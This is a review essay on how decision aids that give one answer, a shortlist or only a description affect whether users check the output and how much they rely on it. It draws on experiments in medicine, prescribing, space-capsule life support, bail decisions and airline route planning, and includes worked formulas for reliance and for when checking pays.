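# Single answers and shortlists in decision aids: effects on checking and reliance

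## Kinds of decision aid and how reliance is measured

A decision aid is software that helps a person decide but leaves the final decision to them. Doctors use such aids to read scans, pilots use them to diagnose faults, police officers use them to match faces, and many people now ask chatbots everyday questions. Some aids give one answer, some give a shortlist for the user to choose from, and some describe the case without recommending anything. Every aid is sometimes wrong, so it matters whether users look at other evidence before accepting its output. The form of the output may affect whether they do.

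A doctor who sees a small shadow in the lung on a chest scan could use one of three kinds of decision aid. A single-answer aid displays one diagnosis, such as lung cancer. A shortlist aid removes most of the possible diagnoses and displays the few that remain: lung cancer, tuberculosis and fungal infection, for example. A descriptive aid reports a state, a risk or a piece of evidence, such as that the shadow measures 14 millimetres and has grown since the last scan. With any of them, the doctor makes the diagnosis.

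Suppose the patient has sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can leave similar shadows. The single-answer aid is plainly wrong. The shortlist is also wrong because it leaves out the right answer, which is a missing-answer error. This error is harder to notice because the list shows three reasonable candidates and nothing indicates that another is missing. The descriptive aid may have every measurement right, but the doctor can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

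### Levels of automation

The distinction between offering one option and offering a few goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. It sets out ten levels of automation in a three-page table, which later authors usually shorten to one line per level. In the common short version, the computer gives no help at level 1 and offers the complete set of alternatives at level 2. At level 3 it narrows the selection to a few, as a shortlist aid does, and at level 4 it suggests one, as a single-answer aid does. From level 5 upwards the computer also acts, at first only with the person's approval and at level 10 without consulting anyone. Some printed versions number the levels differently, so a bare "level 3" in an article needs checking.

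Researchers still sort software by how many options it offers. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers 36 papers on programs for exploring data through interactive charts, and in 20 of them the software offers a few options. One system in the review proposes several alternative designs and also has a simplified module that recommends a single next step.

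The scale ranks aids by how much of the choosing and acting the computer takes over. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that it predicts how people behave in complex work, and they question why design guidance still relies on it so heavily. Some experimental results fit their doubt. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 42 engineering students one of three aids for a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The first aid only named the fault, the second also listed the repair steps, and the third, the most automated, carried out the steps once the student confirmed. The first time the aid named a wrong fault, 43% of students with the first aid followed it, compared with 50% with the second and 36% with the third. The percentages did not rise with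 the level of automation, though groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real difference.

Descriptive aids have no obvious place on the ten-level scale. They fit better into a scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 and that Manzey and colleagues use, which sorts aids by the stage of work they support: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a response or carrying it out. Descriptive aids support only the first two stages. The boundary between analysis and response selection depends on the user's task. A fault diagnosis counts as analysis because the user must still decide on a repair, but a diagnosis is the answer itself for a doctor whose job is to name the disease.

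### What a format is made of

Number of options, wording and freedom to leave the output are separate features, and a designer can set each of them independently.

Decision aids differ most obviously in how many options they present. They also differ in whether they give the doctor information, such as "probably lung cancer", or an instruction, such as "refer for biopsy". A third difference is whether the doctor can give an answer the aid didn't offer. An optional shortlist lets the doctor enter sarcoidosis even if it isn't listed, while a binding one requires a choice from the list. A single answer can also come close to binding if the hospital demands a written justification from anyone who overrules it.

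Studies often change more than one feature of a decision aid at once. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for ice forming on the aircraft. One aid reported whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane. The other also recommended a response. The aids therefore differed both in the number of responses they offered (none or one) and in whether they informed or instructed, so either difference could explain a change in the pilots' behaviour. The same problem arises when an experimenter compares a single answer that people may overrule with a list from which they must choose. If the list group does better, the extra options may have helped, or the ban on answers outside the list may have stopped people from replacing good advice with bad guesses.

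### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance.

Research on cockpits and control rooms distinguishes commission errors from omission errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong cue, as when the doctor treats for cancer because the aid displayed it. An omission error is failing to act because no cue came, as when the aid marks nothing on the scan and the doctor misses a tumour. However, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on people's tendency to monitor automation too little, uses "omission error" to mean a failure to act on an accurate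 signal, which is nearly the opposite.

Both errors can result from automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. A shortlist that omits the correct answer can cause both at once. Because the list includes tuberculosis but not sarcoidosis, the doctor settles on tuberculosis without ever considering sarcoidosis.

### A worked example

The 100 cases below are invented only to show how the measures work. Each has one right answer. A single-answer aid gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and its users respond as follows.

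| | Aid right (80 cases) | Aid wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Users follow the aid | 72, all correct | 15, all incorrect |
| Users reject the aid | 8, all incorrect | 5, of which 4 correct |

Over-reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Under-reliance is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Joint accuracy, the share of cases that the user and the aid together get right, is (72 + 4) out of 100, or 76%.

The general formula is short. Let *a* be the aid's accuracy, *u* the under-reliance rate, *o* the over-reliance rate, and *r* the share of rejected wrong answers that users replace with the right one. Then

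joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)*r*

which gives 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.76.

The aid alone would have scored 80%, but the users did worse because they rejected 8 right answers and corrected only 4 wrong ones. Their high over-reliance rate does not explain the loss, since people who accepted all 100 answers unread would have had an over-reliance rate of 100% and still scored 80%. A low over-reliance rate therefore does not guarantee good decisions, and people with a high rate may still do better with the aid than without it.

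If the same users get an optional shortlist that contains the right answer in 90 of the 100 cases, the list's coverage is 90%. Researchers call such a list a prediction set when a statistical model produces it for one case, and some methods let the designer choose a target coverage in advance. If users answer correctly in 81 of the 90 covered cases and in 2 of the 10 cases where the list omits the right answer, their accuracy is 83%. With a binding list, they could not have given those 2 answers, and their accuracy would have been 81%.

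Over-reliance and under-reliance are hard to apply to this second tally. In 9 cases the right answer was on the list and the user still went wrong. A user who picked a wrong option from such a list was following an aid that included the right answer, so the error is neither over-reliance nor under-reliance. The 8 cases in which the list lacked the right answer and the user didn't find it are also ambiguous. Picking a listed option in those cases is over-reliance, but rejecting the list and then guessing wrong is not, and the final score doesn't distinguish between them. Coverage of 90% is also less impressive than it looks next to an accuracy of 80%, since a long enough list covers everything. Final accuracy is a safer measure for comparing formats. It is almost the only one for descriptive aids, because they give the user no recommended answer to follow or reject.

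### Why agreement is not evidence of blind trust

In the single-answer example, users agreed with the aid in 87 of 100 cases. A user who worked through every case independently and made no mistakes would have agreed in 80, the cases where the aid was right. A high rate of agreement alone therefore doesn't show that users accepted the aid's answers without checking them.

Raees and Papangelis object that two common measures of reliance do not account for whether the advice was right. The agreement fraction is the share of cases in which the user's answer matches the aid's, and the switch fraction is the share in which the user changes their first answer after seeing the advice. Each measure appears in eight of their 22 studies.

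Most experimenters try to separate reliance from coincidental agreement by recording a first answer before they show the advice; 20 of the 22 studies did so. Each case then has a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer, each of which may be right or wrong, giving eight possible outcomes. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that use only the cases in which either the user's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often users whose first answer was wrong switch to the aid's right answer. Relative self-reliance is how often users whose first answer was right keep it against wrong advice. Both rates exclude cases in which the user and the aid were both right from the start, so their initial agreement does not count as reliance.

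The two-step procedure has a limitation for studying checking. A person who must answer first has already looked at the case by the time the advice appears. In a clinic or on a phone, the output often comes first, and the procedure cannot show whether the user then looks at anything else.

Disagreement with an aid is no better than agreement as evidence of whether the user checked its output. A doctor may overrule an aid after rereading the scan, because its last three outputs were bad, or out of dislike for the software, and all three cases are recorded as rejections.

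### Measuring checking directly

Checking, or verification, means consulting evidence independent of the aid's output before accepting that output. Researchers have often inferred whether people checked from their results. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that many studies treat missing an error, or reacting to it slowly, as the sign of complacency. This confuses behaviour with outcome, because it classes people who check carefully but still miss the error as complacent and overlooks skipped checks when the aid happens to be right.

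Direct measures record what the user did. The main ones are the sources opened, the time spent before accepting the output, and searches outside the tool, such as a web search after a chatbot's reply. Users may spend the time before accepting on rereading the output itself, and search logs miss users who compare the answer with what they already know. Counting opened sources works best when the experimenter can say which sources the case required, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

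The life-support simulation was built to measure checking. Manzey and colleagues hid the system's readings until the student clicked on them, and each click revealed one reading or graph for ten seconds. A task analysis had identified the readings needed to confirm each fault, usually two to four. The researchers could then compare the readings a student opened with those needed, and measure the time from the alarm to the first repair order.

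By this measure the students were diligent, opening an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was working properly. Yet 18 of the 42 followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. The fault was not especially hard to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students in the manual group got it right.

Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed; three of these remembered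 a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a low one. Only one knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

Percentages based on only eleven errors are imprecise, but these errors do show that people can open a source without taking it in. A click log records only that they opened it. A hospital audit of whether doctors opened the original scan would have passed five of these eleven students.

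### The duty to check

A user may also believe that someone must check the output before using it, or a rule may require it. This duty to check is different from actually checking. In both life-support experiments, the instructors explicitly warned the students to verify each diagnosis before ordering a repair, but some students did not do so fully. The researchers asked the students about trust rather than whether they felt obliged to check, so their sense of obligation is unknown.

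The subjective measures that Raees and Papangelis found most often were confidence, trust, mental demand, usefulness and understanding of the advice. A felt duty to check was not among them, probably because the standard questionnaires come from research on trust and researchers can calculate reliance rates from recorded decisions without a questionnaire. Asking is also risky, since a participant who reads "Did you feel you had to verify this?" learns what the experiment is about and may start verifying. Manzey and colleagues worried about the same effect with their trust question, so they hid it among 17 others.

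Trust ratings are a poor substitute for a measure of checking. In the second life-support experiment, some students met a wrong diagnosis at the very start. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply and then recovered over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but they did not check less as it recovered. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among students who had not yet seen the aid fail.

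### When the answer key is wrong

All the reliance scores require a known right answer. In medicine that answer is often another expert's opinion, and Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, measured how much the results depend on whose opinion is used. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once unaided and once with a deliberately imperfect single-answer classifier. The X-rays came with labels from a public repository. A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents regraded them without seeing those labels and put 23 of the 50 in a borderline grade that counts as neither healthy nor diseased.

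The students' decisions with the classifier stayed the same, but the proportion counted as over-reliance depended on which images were included and how they were labelled. It was 15.6% with the repository labels, 11.4% with the same labels after the 23 borderline images were dropped, and 7.8% when the remaining 27 images were scored by the panel's grades instead.

The last step concerned five images that the repository labelled healthy and the panel judged diseased. The classifier had labelled three of them diseased, so 101 decisions to agree with it changed from over-reliance to justified agreement. It had labelled the other two healthy, so 51 decisions to agree with it changed from justified agreement to over-reliance.

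These percentages are shares of all decisions, whereas the 75% in the worked example is a share of the cases in which the aid was wrong. As shares of those cases, the students' figures are roughly 52%, 44% and 35%. Published rates use both denominators, and comparing them without converting will show differences that do not exist.

How the 23 borderline cases were classified mattered just as much, because it changed both the measured amount of over-reliance and the apparent main type of error. When all 23 were counted as healthy, the students' 2,550 aided decisions included 354 instances of over-reliance, and in 247 of these the student accepted a false alarm from the aid. When all 23 were counted as diseased, there were 533 instances, and in all of them the student accepted the aid's failure to detect disease.

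The classifier also appeared less useful on the clear images scored by the panel. Under the repository labels, it raised students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. On the 27 clear images, accuracy under the panel's scoring rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not significant in the main statistical test. Most of the original improvement came from the borderline images, where the classifier moved students towards the repository's labels. The researchers had trained it on labels from that same repository, so part of the improvement may reflect closer agreement with one set of graders rather than better diagnosis.

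Baltay and colleagues can defend the finding that the same behaviour looked different when scored against two expert keys, the repository's and the panel's, but they do not claim that the panel was right. The panel's readers agreed only slightly on the full five-grade scale (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and on average they graded more severely than the repository had.

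Errors in the answer key may affect some formats more than others. When two experts choose neighbouring grades, a shortlist that includes both grades contains the right answer whichever expert is correct, but whether a single answer counts as right depends on which expert's grade is used as the key. Over-reliance figures are therefore probably less trustworthy for single-answer aids than for shortlists when experts disagree about the labels.

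## When checking an aid is worth the effort

Checking takes time, and usually it only confirms an output that was right. Whether it is worth doing depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that the output is wrong, the chance *d* that checking finds and corrects the error, the loss *L* from an error that gets through, and the cost *c* of checking. On average, a check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

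with *L* and *c* in the same unit, such as money or hours. Suppose *d* is 0.6, *L* is 100 and *c* is 5. If the aid is wrong in 10% of cases, checking saves 0.10 × 0.6 × 100 = 6 per case and costs 5, so it pays. If the aid is wrong in 5% of cases, checking saves only 3 and does not pay. The break-even error rate is *c* divided by *d* × *L*, or about 8.3%.

With the 5% aid, accepting every output unread is cheaper than checking when an error costs 100, but checking saves 30 per case when an error costs 1,000.

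The rule doesn't count the harm done when checking leads someone to reject a right answer. If that happens in 3% of the cases where the aid was right, then at *p* = 0.10 the expected loss is 0.90 × 0.03 × 100 = 2.7 per case. This reduces the saving from 6 to 3.3, so checking is no longer worth the effort.

To predict behaviour, the rule needs the user's own estimates of the four quantities, which may be badly off. Trust affects only the estimate of *p*. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions the common assumption that people check less as they trust more, and points out that the effort of checking differs greatly between settings. Users of older decision aids often had no practical way to check when deciding, whereas a chatbot user can look a fact up in seconds. Because *c* is so small, a user who trusts the chatbot may still check it.

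### How the format changes each term

A user can accept a single answer as it stands, so any checking is extra work. A doctor who reads "lung cancer", for example, can enter it and move on. Finished output may be especially easy to reuse. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story. Those who saw a complete AI answer reused more of it than those who saw only key points and a suggested structure. However, the complete answers came with an analytical task and the outlines with a creative one, so the task may explain the difference. None of the suggestions was wrong, so the experiment shows reuse rather than over-reliance.

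With a shortlist of two or more, the user has to choose, and so has to do some comparing. A doctor deciding between lung cancer, tuberculosis and fungal infection will probably look at the scan again, and once it is open, checking takes little extra effort. But the doctor could also just pick the most familiar diagnosis.

Comparing the listed diseases does not make the doctor ask whether the right one is missing. Suppose the list omits the right answer in 10% of cases, and a search beyond the list would find it only 20% of the time, because nothing on the screen hints at what to look for. With *L* = 100 and *c* = 5 as before, that search reduces the expected loss by 0.10 × 0.2 × 100 = 2, which is less than *c*. So a doctor who carefully compares the listed diseases may still have good reason not to look for others. With a binding shortlist, *d* is zero for these errors unless the doctor can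 refuse to answer or pass the case on.

Extra information on the screen can change the user's estimate of *p*, sometimes in a direction the designer doesn't want. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. With one of them, participants reported relying on the AI more than people who saw no uncertainty display (0.743 against 0.675). One participant reported not verifying because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

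### When disagreeing has its own cost

The discussion so far assumes that the user loses nothing by overruling the aid. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, drop that assumption. In their model, a recommendation becomes the default, and a mistake made by overruling it hurts the user more than the same mistake made by following it.

The main example is a judge who must jail or release a defendant before trial. An algorithm recommends one or the other, but the judge also knows things the algorithm does not, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. The judge can mistakenly jail someone who would have behaved, or release someone who then offends or fails to appear. The algorithm's designer and the judge both want to minimise the harm from these mistakes, but the judge also suffers a penalty, Δ, after releasing someone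 against a "jail" recommendation if the release turns out badly. The full model also allows a penalty in the other direction.

If each mistake carries a loss of 1, a judge who faces no penalty should release anyone whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If a bad release after a "jail" recommendation carries an added penalty of Δ, the judge will release only defendants whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 1 + Δ), which is 25% when Δ is 2. Consider a defendant whose risk is 40% after the judge has weighed everything, including a "jail" recommendation. Release has an expected loss of 0.4 and jail 0.6, so release is better. But the penalty raises the judge's own loss from a bad release to 3 and the expected loss of release to 1.2, so the judge jails the defendant.

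McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty never makes people follow recommendations less and never improves their decisions from the designer's point of view. What the judge learned in court has less influence on the outcome. A recommendation can even lead to worse decisions than no recommendation. Suppose a judge working alone would decide 90 of 100 cases correctly, and an algorithm would get 80 right. If the judge is never certain and the penalties are large enough, the judge follows the algorithm every time and gets 80 right.

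One remedy is to withhold some recommendations. In the simplest version of the model, the judge and the algorithm each receive a separate number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defendant offends exactly when the two numbers add up to at least 1. The two-way algorithm recommends jail when its number is above one half. The three-way algorithm makes no recommendation when its number is in the middle third. The table gives the share of wrong decisions when each mistake counts as a loss of 1.

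| What the judge receives | Wrong decisions, no penalty | Wrong decisions, penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| "Jail" or "release" | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| "Jail", "release" or no recommendation | 8.3% | 9.0% |

Withholding helps more with a penalty (5.0 percentage points) than without one (4.2), but most of the gain does not depend on the penalty. It arises because silence in the middle third serves as a third message, and the judge gets more information from three possible messages than from two.

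McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding an exact risk score can help, even though it deprives the judge of information. In their second example, the true risk is the average of the judge's number and the algorithm's. Suppose the algorithm's score is 51%, just over the line at which jail becomes the implied recommendation. A judge without a penalty would release 48% of such defendants, depending on what came out in court. With a penalty of 2, the judge releases none of them. A score so close to the line gives almost no information about which decision is right, but the judge still faces the full penalty. If the algorithm withholds the score, the judge goes back to using the evidence from court.

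The penalty could come from institutions or from psychology. A doctor who harms a patient after departing from a recommended procedure may have to defend that choice in a malpractice case, and some rules are designed to penalize disagreement. The pressure is often lopsided, because an unnecessary test rarely causes an outcry and nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The psychological explanation is loss aversion, which means that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If the judge compares each result with what the recommended action would have produced, and counts losses double, a mistake made by going against the recommendation counts twice as much.

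McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a penalty, *k*, for every departure from the advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. People may then follow advice that they know to be wrong. The penalty also makes checking less useful, because a user who finds an error incurs *k* by acting on it. Checking is then worthwhile only if *p* × *d* × (*L* − *k*) > *c*. In the example with a 10% error rate, a *k* of 20 reduces the gain from 6 to 4.8, and checking is no longer worthwhile.

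A shortlist probably reduces this pressure among the listed options, since none of them is the sole default. Choosing an unlisted option may still feel like departing from the aid's advice. The model does not cover shortlists, so this is a guess.

### Does withholding advice help in practice?

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested withholding an AI's predictions from people who were deciding whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The AI had deferred to a human on all the test pictures because its predictions were uncertain. Participants were right 60.2% of the time when they did not see the AI's prediction and 57.8% when they did. They did best, at 61.9%, when a message told them that the AI had deferred but did not reveal its prediction. With no message at all, they scored 58.4%.

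The study's design favored withholding the AI's predictions. The researchers had balanced the pictures so that the AI was right on only half of them, no better than a coin toss, but participants had seen it get nine out of ten right in the practice round. They had reason to think *p*, the chance that the AI was wrong, was about 0.1 when it was really 0.5. The result supports hiding bad advice that people expect to be good, but it does not show that a recommendation works as a default that takes effort to override.

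In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide which advice to hide. For each type of case, they estimate how often people go wrong with the advice and without it. If the error rate is 30% without advice and 20% with it, showing the advice reduces errors by 10 percentage points. If the rate is 10% without advice and 15% with it, the advice does harm and should stay hidden. When the budget allows advice in only some cases, it is shown where it reduces errors most. A policy based on poor estimates can do worse than never showing advice.

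In two user studies, Giacchetta and colleagues found that this policy did better than letting people choose when to see the advice, or about as well, depending on the task. A simulation suggested that the results may have been uneven partly because people follow advice less when it arrives automatically than when they have asked for it. That fits poorly with the idea that any displayed recommendation becomes a default.

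### Experiments on the cost of checking

Lyell and Coiera's review *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017) was an early attempt to relate errors to the difficulty of checking. They rated how complex it was to verify the automation in each of 40 papers. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis task where verification was complex. Human factors specialists had mostly believed that the bias arose only when people had several tasks to do at once. The evidence was patchy, because only six papers concerned health care and few reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

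A direct test did not support this idea. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system that warned of unsafe prescriptions but was sometimes wrong. Simple cases involved three drugs, while complex cases involved eight and had more patient details to compare against each drug. Students made more errors when the software was wrong, but neither complexity nor interruptions affected how many they made.

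*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) examines when students in the same experiment opened the built-in drug reference. When the software failed to flag a dangerous drug, fewer students looked that drug up than when they had no software. The rule predicts this if students took the absence of a warning to mean that *p* was low. Complexity had no detectable effect on whether they opened the page they needed.

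In cases where students used the reference, they spent 33.6% of their time reading it when there were three drugs and 19.5% when there were eight. Given the typical length of a case, that is very roughly 55 seconds for three drugs and 63 seconds for eight, so students spent only slightly longer reading even though they had far more to check.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the most systematic experiments on the effort of checking. Earlier studies had generally found that explaining an AI's answer did not reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that those explanations took about as much effort to check as doing the task. In five online studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In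 some conditions it also showed its path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

Without an explanation, people followed wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. Explaining the suggestion with a highlighted path made no clear difference in either, although the researchers had expected it to help in medium mazes. It did reduce over-reliance in the hardest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow than a highlighted path, and people accepted more wrong answers with them. None of the 15 people shown a path that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer.

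The researchers also varied *L* by changing the pay. People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, people valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to use.

These results are good evidence that effort and reward affect over-reliance, but the mazes were unusually favourable to checking. Anyone who followed a wrong path would see it cross a wall, so *d* was close to 1. A written case for lung cancer contains no such obvious sign of error. The studies also measured only whether people accepted wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which sorts earlier research by what it measured, lists the maze work under reliance and not under verification. It is reasonable to infer from people's answers that they chose to check when checking took little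 effort, but the studies did not record them checking.

Harder tasks do not always increase reliance. Welzel and Vincent cite an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which students used less AI-generated text as their assignments demanded more advanced thinking.

### Behaviour the rule does not explain

People sometimes check an aid's advice and still follow it when it is wrong. In a flight-planning experiment, some participants accepted a poor computer-generated plan even after seriously searching for alternatives. A high *c*, the effort of checking, cannot explain this, because they had already searched. Loss aversion might explain it if rejecting the computer's plan felt risky. It seems at least as likely that the suggestion changed how they judged the alternatives, and the rule has no term for that.

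In the prescribing experiment, 46% of students missed a dangerous drug when the software was wrong, despite having opened the page that would have revealed the problem. With no software, 35% did. These figures correspond to *d* values of about 0.54 and 0.65. The comparison is loose because the students who opened the page may have differed between the two conditions, but it suggests that *d* depends partly on what the aid has just displayed, as well as on how clear the evidence is.

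One rival explanation is that people's attention is overloaded. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. That could explain why people look at information without taking it in, but it doesn't fit the prescribing results well. Interruptions made no difference to those results, and an earlier analysis found that students who missed dangerous drugs reported less mental load than those who made no errors. The students who missed the drugs may have made less effort, which would fit the cost-benefit account better.

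People may also misjudge how much a check is worth. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models users who misperceive how much their own information overlaps with the AI's. A doctor who reads the same blurred scan as the aid and reaches the same diagnosis may feel that two sources agree, although both relied on the same scan. The *d* of the doctor's check is then much lower than it seems.

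Finally, people in the same situation differ widely in how often they check. Every student in the prescribing experiment received the same instructions, and no real patient was at risk, yet 34 of the 120 opened the reference in every case and 11 never opened it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which let people check a chatbot's answers against any source they liked, also found that over-reliance and under-reliance varied from person to person, but could not identify why. Some of the students who always checked may have felt a duty to do so whatever the odds. Attributing a higher *L* or a lower *c* to them afterwards explains nothing unless someone measures those terms separately.

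## How one suggested answer changes the search for evidence

In the prescribing experiment, students who opened the right page missed dangerous drugs more often when they had also seen the software's output. From the start of a search, a suggestion can change which alternatives people consider and how closely they read the evidence.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied this in 30 airline pilots who had to reroute flights around storms. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers recorded which weather displays they opened and which routes they tried.

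Every pilot had a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and software that worked out the fuel and flying time for any route. The three groups, of ten pilots each, differed in the help they had finding a route. The sketching group drew routes by clicking on one waypoint after another. The request group could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The automatic group had both tools, but each flight began with a route on the screen that the computer had chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain. This made the automatic version a single-answer aid, although pilots could reject the answer.

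All 30 pilots planned the same four flights in the same order. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route or a similar one, and how many tried more than one kind of route on the screen, such as one north of the storm and one south of it.

| Flight | What the pilots did | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Took the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
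| | Tried more than one kind | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | Went the computer's way (north) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| | Tried more than one kind | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3 | Took the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | Tried more than one kind | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4 | Went the computer's way (north) | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| | Tried more than one kind | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Drawing a route and accepting one

In Case 1, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. The computer's route turned back towards the destination early, which kept the flight short but took it close to the storm's forecast position. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with access to computer suggestions chose this route. Only two of the sketchers did, while six stayed further north for longer.

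Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to drawing the route. A pilot who builds a route leg by leg must decide at a waypoint whether to turn or carry on. He zooms in on the map, sees that the shorter leg runs close to the storm, and starts to wonder what happens if the forecast is wrong. Several sketchers voiced this reasoning aloud. Most pilots with a computer route never considered where to turn, because the route already included the turns. Most looked at the route on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm, and accepted it. Every sketcher displayed the airways that a flight could follow, but only half of the automatic group did.

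The case is good evidence that a suggestion changes both the search and the choice, because the gap between two pilots in ten and nine in ten is much too large to be chance. It is not evidence of harm, since the computer's route and the wider ones were all reasonable. Two sketchers even wasted some fuel by leaving the original route later than they should have.

The researchers had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty in the forecast, but they had not noticed that the prediction applied to this flight. They admit that, as designers, they made the same oversight as the pilots who accepted the computer's route.

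### A poor suggestion

Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was the main test. Thunderstorms were scattered across the route, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. Because the computer treated the forecast as certain, it first suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have merged. A western route was better, but the computer would offer it only if the pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain.

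One sketcher in ten chose the poor eastern route, compared with three in the request group and four in the automatic group. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group tried more than one kind of route on the screen, more than in either of the other groups. So at least three of the four who chose the poor route had tried another kind before settling on it, which doesn't fit with the four having accepted the computer's answer blindly.

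One of them began by comparing the eastern route with the original plan, before opening any weather display. He then looked at the weather and sketched a western route. The forecast showed moderate turbulence along its last third, so he dropped it and went back to the computer's suggestion. In the interview afterwards, he said he preferred the western route.

Several pilots in the automatic group reasoned in much the same way. They ruled out the western route on a single criterion, a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky called elimination by aspects, and chose the eastern route by default. They showed no sign of considering what would happen if the storms on either side of it moved. The criterion also favored the eastern route. The computer had picked that route because the forecast showed no turbulence along it, so any rival the pilots compared on forecast turbulence was likely to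 look worse.

Layton and colleagues therefore find "overreliance" too shallow a label to guide design. In their account, the suggestion took away the step-by-step planning that had made sketchers worry about the forecast, and it gave pilots something to fall back on once they had rejected an alternative for one fault.

This comparison involves few pilots. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.30 for one pilot in ten against four in ten. A gap at least that large would appear in roughly three out of ten such experiments even if the suggestion had no effect on the choice. The evidence for harm is mainly what the pilots said and did while deciding, and the much clearer shift in Case 1.

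Drawing the route by hand did not guarantee a good one either. One sketcher chose the eastern route without any prompting. At each waypoint he picked the next leg that looked safest, and he never compared the whole route with a western one. He too said afterwards that west was clearly better. Another sketcher went round the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route needed. One pilot in the request group used the computer well. He asked for a route, received the eastern one, studied the weather, sketched two western alternatives and flew one of them.

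### Where the suggestion helped

In Case 2, by contrast, the sketchers chose the worse route more often than the other pilots. A line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Oakland to Joliet, with headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. A southern detour used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, but it was tempting because the southern storm looked smaller. Four of the ten sketchers went south, compared with only one of the other 20 pilots.

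The sketchers searched more widely, with eight trying both directions, compared with five in the request group and four in the automatic group. Three sketchers never opened the wind map, compared with seven of the ten pilots in the request group. The request group's better result therefore can't have come from better checking of the winds. Those pilots had a good suggestion, and nine of them followed it and went north.

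Case 4 involved an isolated storm near Dallas. The northern route saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but it broke a common rule among pilots to pass upwind of a thunderstorm. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. The suggestion may have mattered less in this case because there were far fewer plausible routes. Some pilots wanted a bigger margin from the storm, and Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to decide who was right.

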